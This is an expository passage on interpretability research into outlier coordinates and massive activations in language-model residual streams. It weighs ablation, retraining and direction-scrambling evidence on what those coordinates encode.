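In language models, the most extreme alignment scores come from outlier dimensions, and researchers disagree about what these encode. Kaul and colleagues consider them a meaningless by-product of the optimiser, because the same channels have large activations whatever the input text.

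Their experiments show that a language model can perform well without the outliers. The 1.4-billion-parameter model with OrthoAdam and softmax-1 had a perplexity of 13.3, compared with 13.4 for the standard version. But removing outlier coordinates from an already trained model can badly damage it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) mentions the suggestion that the outliers therefore encode task-specific knowledge.

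These findings are compatible because ablation, which sets a coordinate to zero, shows whether a particular trained model depends on that coordinate, while retraining shows whether another model could do equally well without it. A model might depend on an outlier only because its later layers have adapted to the outlier's constant value.

A constant coordinate can also be useful. If coordinate $i$ of the final activation vector always equals $c$, it adds $c\,u_{t,i}$ to the score of token $t$, where $u_t$ is the token's row in the output matrix. This amount depends on the token but not on the input. Suppose $c = 30$, and the row entries are 0.1 for "the" and −0.05 for a rare word. The coordinate then raises the score of "the" by 4.5 relative to the rare word, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 90. This helps the model predict common words more often, even though the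 coordinate carries no information about the text.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found evidence of this in modern language models. They ran eight models on 50,000 passages of 100 words and looked at the last layer's activations. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median activation was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers.

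Setting Pythia-12B's 36 outliers to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, while removing 36 random coordinates had almost no effect. Removing the outliers also raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. With only the outliers kept, the model predicted just 195 different tokens and chose "the" for about 30% of the passages. In the full model, the other coordinates can outweigh this bias when a rarer word fits the context.

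The pattern doesn't hold for every model. Removing the outliers lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points in OPT-13B and 0.4 points in Gemma-9B. In Stable-12B, it lowered accuracy by 19 points but made the predictions less varied. In BERT, the effect was reversed, and Puccetti and colleagues caution that their link between outlier size and token frequency is only a correlation.

Some of the disagreement comes from using similar names for different things. Macocco and colleagues distinguish their outliers, which are large on most inputs, from "massive activations", which are even larger but occur only at particular tokens or positions, mostly in middle layers. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), one or a few early blocks add these massive values to the residual stream, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. The massive values can therefore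 affect the blocks in between but contribute little directly to the final scores.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* argues that massive activations probably have a function, because they reappeared in the protected stream that the redesigned model reads its output from. A stronger penalty on writing to that stream didn't remove them. The share of layers in which the same coordinate was the largest outlier rose from 58% to 96%, and the outlier became more specific to the first token.

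This is evidence against the idea that massive activations exist only because one stream has to hold both intermediate work and the answer. It is much weaker evidence against Kaul and colleagues' hypothesis that the optimiser produces outliers. All the models within each size used the same optimiser, so if the hypothesis is right, we would expect outliers in the redesigned model too.

### A coordinate that signals uncertainty

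A coordinate can be large on every input and still carry information about the text. If its value ranges from 20 to 30, it is always an outlier, but later layers could still use the variation within that range.

An informal analysis of a GPT-2-scale model suggests that coordinate 275, one of 768 in the residual stream, signals uncertainty. When the final activation lies entirely in that coordinate, with the right sign, the model predicts roughly the overall frequencies of tokens, as if it had no context. Feed-forward neurons can push the coordinate's value one way when the next token is hard to predict and the other way when it is easy.

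The signal is spread over several coordinates, however. The direction that best reproduced the token frequencies had about half of its magnitude in coordinate 275 and a quarter in each of coordinates 360 and 573. Coordinate 360 responded more strongly to tokens that start a document, and 573 to tokens that continue a word. The analysis didn't ablate these coordinates. The model also had no output bias, which could have stored the token frequencies instead.

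The analysis traces the signal to the random starting embedding of "the", whose value at coordinate 275 was −3.7. Because "the" is so common, this value shifted the average activation at that coordinate, and the first training steps amplified the shift. But if the starting embeddings are Gaussian, the embedding of "the" is equally likely to point in any direction. Under a rotation-equivariant optimiser, the same amplification would strengthen that direction rather than its largest coordinate. We still need Adam or another axis-dependent part of training to explain why so few coordinates ended up with the signal.

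Sparse autoencoders approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers hope that these directions correspond to interpretable features. The informal TinyStories comparison of Adam and SGD mentions early evidence that such features align with outlier channels, but gives no data. Even if this holds up, it might not be evidence that those channels carry concepts. Sparse autoencoders are trained to minimise squared error, which strongly favours reproducing very large coordinates whether or not they represent a concept.

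### Directions that depend on the prediction

In August 2026 forum posts about a new preprint, Guda argues that a model's residual stream also has privileged directions that change with what the model is about to predict. Guda calls the output-matrix row for the predicted token $P$. After removing each activation vector's component along $P$, Guda sorts the remaining directions by how much the activations vary along them over a set of prompts. The few directions with the most variation form group $D$, the next group is $S$, and the thousands that remain form $F$.

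Across ten instruction-tuned models, $D$ had an effective dimension of only about 4 on a set of short questions, and wider models didn't have a larger $D$. To see what each group does, Guda scrambled it by applying a fixed random rotation within the group at every step of text generation, about 70% of the way through the network. Scrambling $D$ changed the first token for 64% of prompts. When $S$ was scrambled, the output first differed after five or six tokens on average, compared with about 23 when 12 random directions were scrambled. Scrambling $D$ also changed the kind of response in 42% of outputs, compared with 9% for $S$. For example, it made a model comment on a story prompt instead of continuing it.

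These results show that the high-variance directions influence the output, but not that $P$ is the reason they matter more than random directions. Activations vary most along $D$, so scrambling $D$ probably changes the activations more than scrambling random directions does. Guda acknowledges that the random control is imperfect.

Removing $P$ may also change little. Guda reports that $P$ lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation. This is unsurprising, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically about 89 degrees apart. At such angles, removing $P$ takes away about 1% or less of the squared length along one of those directions. $D$ could therefore be close to what an ordinary principal component analysis would find.

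Guda found that activations cluster locally more tightly in $D$ than in $F$, which does suggest a difference. Sorting directions by variation without removing $P$ reproduced 80% of this difference in clustering on the simplest prompts but only 46% on the most varied ones. Repeating the analysis with a wrong or random token in place of $P$ would help show whether the prediction matters, and Guda lists this as an open test.

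Even if the results hold up, they don't concern basis alignment. If we rotated the residual stream and adjusted the weights to match, $P$, $D$, $S$ and $F$ would all rotate with it and none of the measurements would change, so a stream with a token-wise kurtosis of 3 could have exactly the same structure. The evidence so far comes from a single author, who has made the code public, and the scrambling experiments cover only one depth. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, reversed part of the pattern, since scrambling $S$ changed its first token more often than scrambling $D$ did.

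### What each measurement can support

| Measurement | Reasonable conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis far above the rotated baseline | Some standard axes are statistically unusual | Whether any neuron tracks a concept |
| Kurtosis near the baseline | Extreme coordinates don't dominate the layer | Whether neurons track common concepts |
| Top-activating inputs | A guess about what a neuron responds to | How it behaves on other inputs |
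| Concept overlap before and after rotation | Neurons match the labelled concepts better than random directions do | Whether other directions match them even better |
| Ablation of one coordinate | The trained model depends on it | What it represents, and whether a retrained model would need it |
| Rotating, freezing and retraining | Whether later layers can adapt to the new axes | Whether neurons have single meanings |
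| Scrambling a group of directions | The group influences the output | Which concepts it carries, if any |

Before claiming that a neuron represents a concept, a researcher should test the neuron on inputs from across its whole activation range, including examples of the concept that don't activate it. For example, a neuron might be active on 1% of tokens, all of them French. If 10% of all tokens are French, the neuron is inactive on nine tenths of them, so "French" is probably too broad a label, even though all the neuron's top-activating examples would be French.

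The most direct way to test whether alignment is related to meaning would be to count concept neurons in language models that differ only in their optimiser. Kaul and colleagues' Adam and OrthoAdam models with softmax-1 and single-scale RMSNorm would be suitable, because they differ greatly in kurtosis but hardly in perplexity. If many more residual-stream coordinates matched concepts in the Adam model, the optimiser's preferred axes would be helping to separate concepts as well as producing outliers. Equal counts would mean that the extra kurtosis under Adam has little to do with interpretability.
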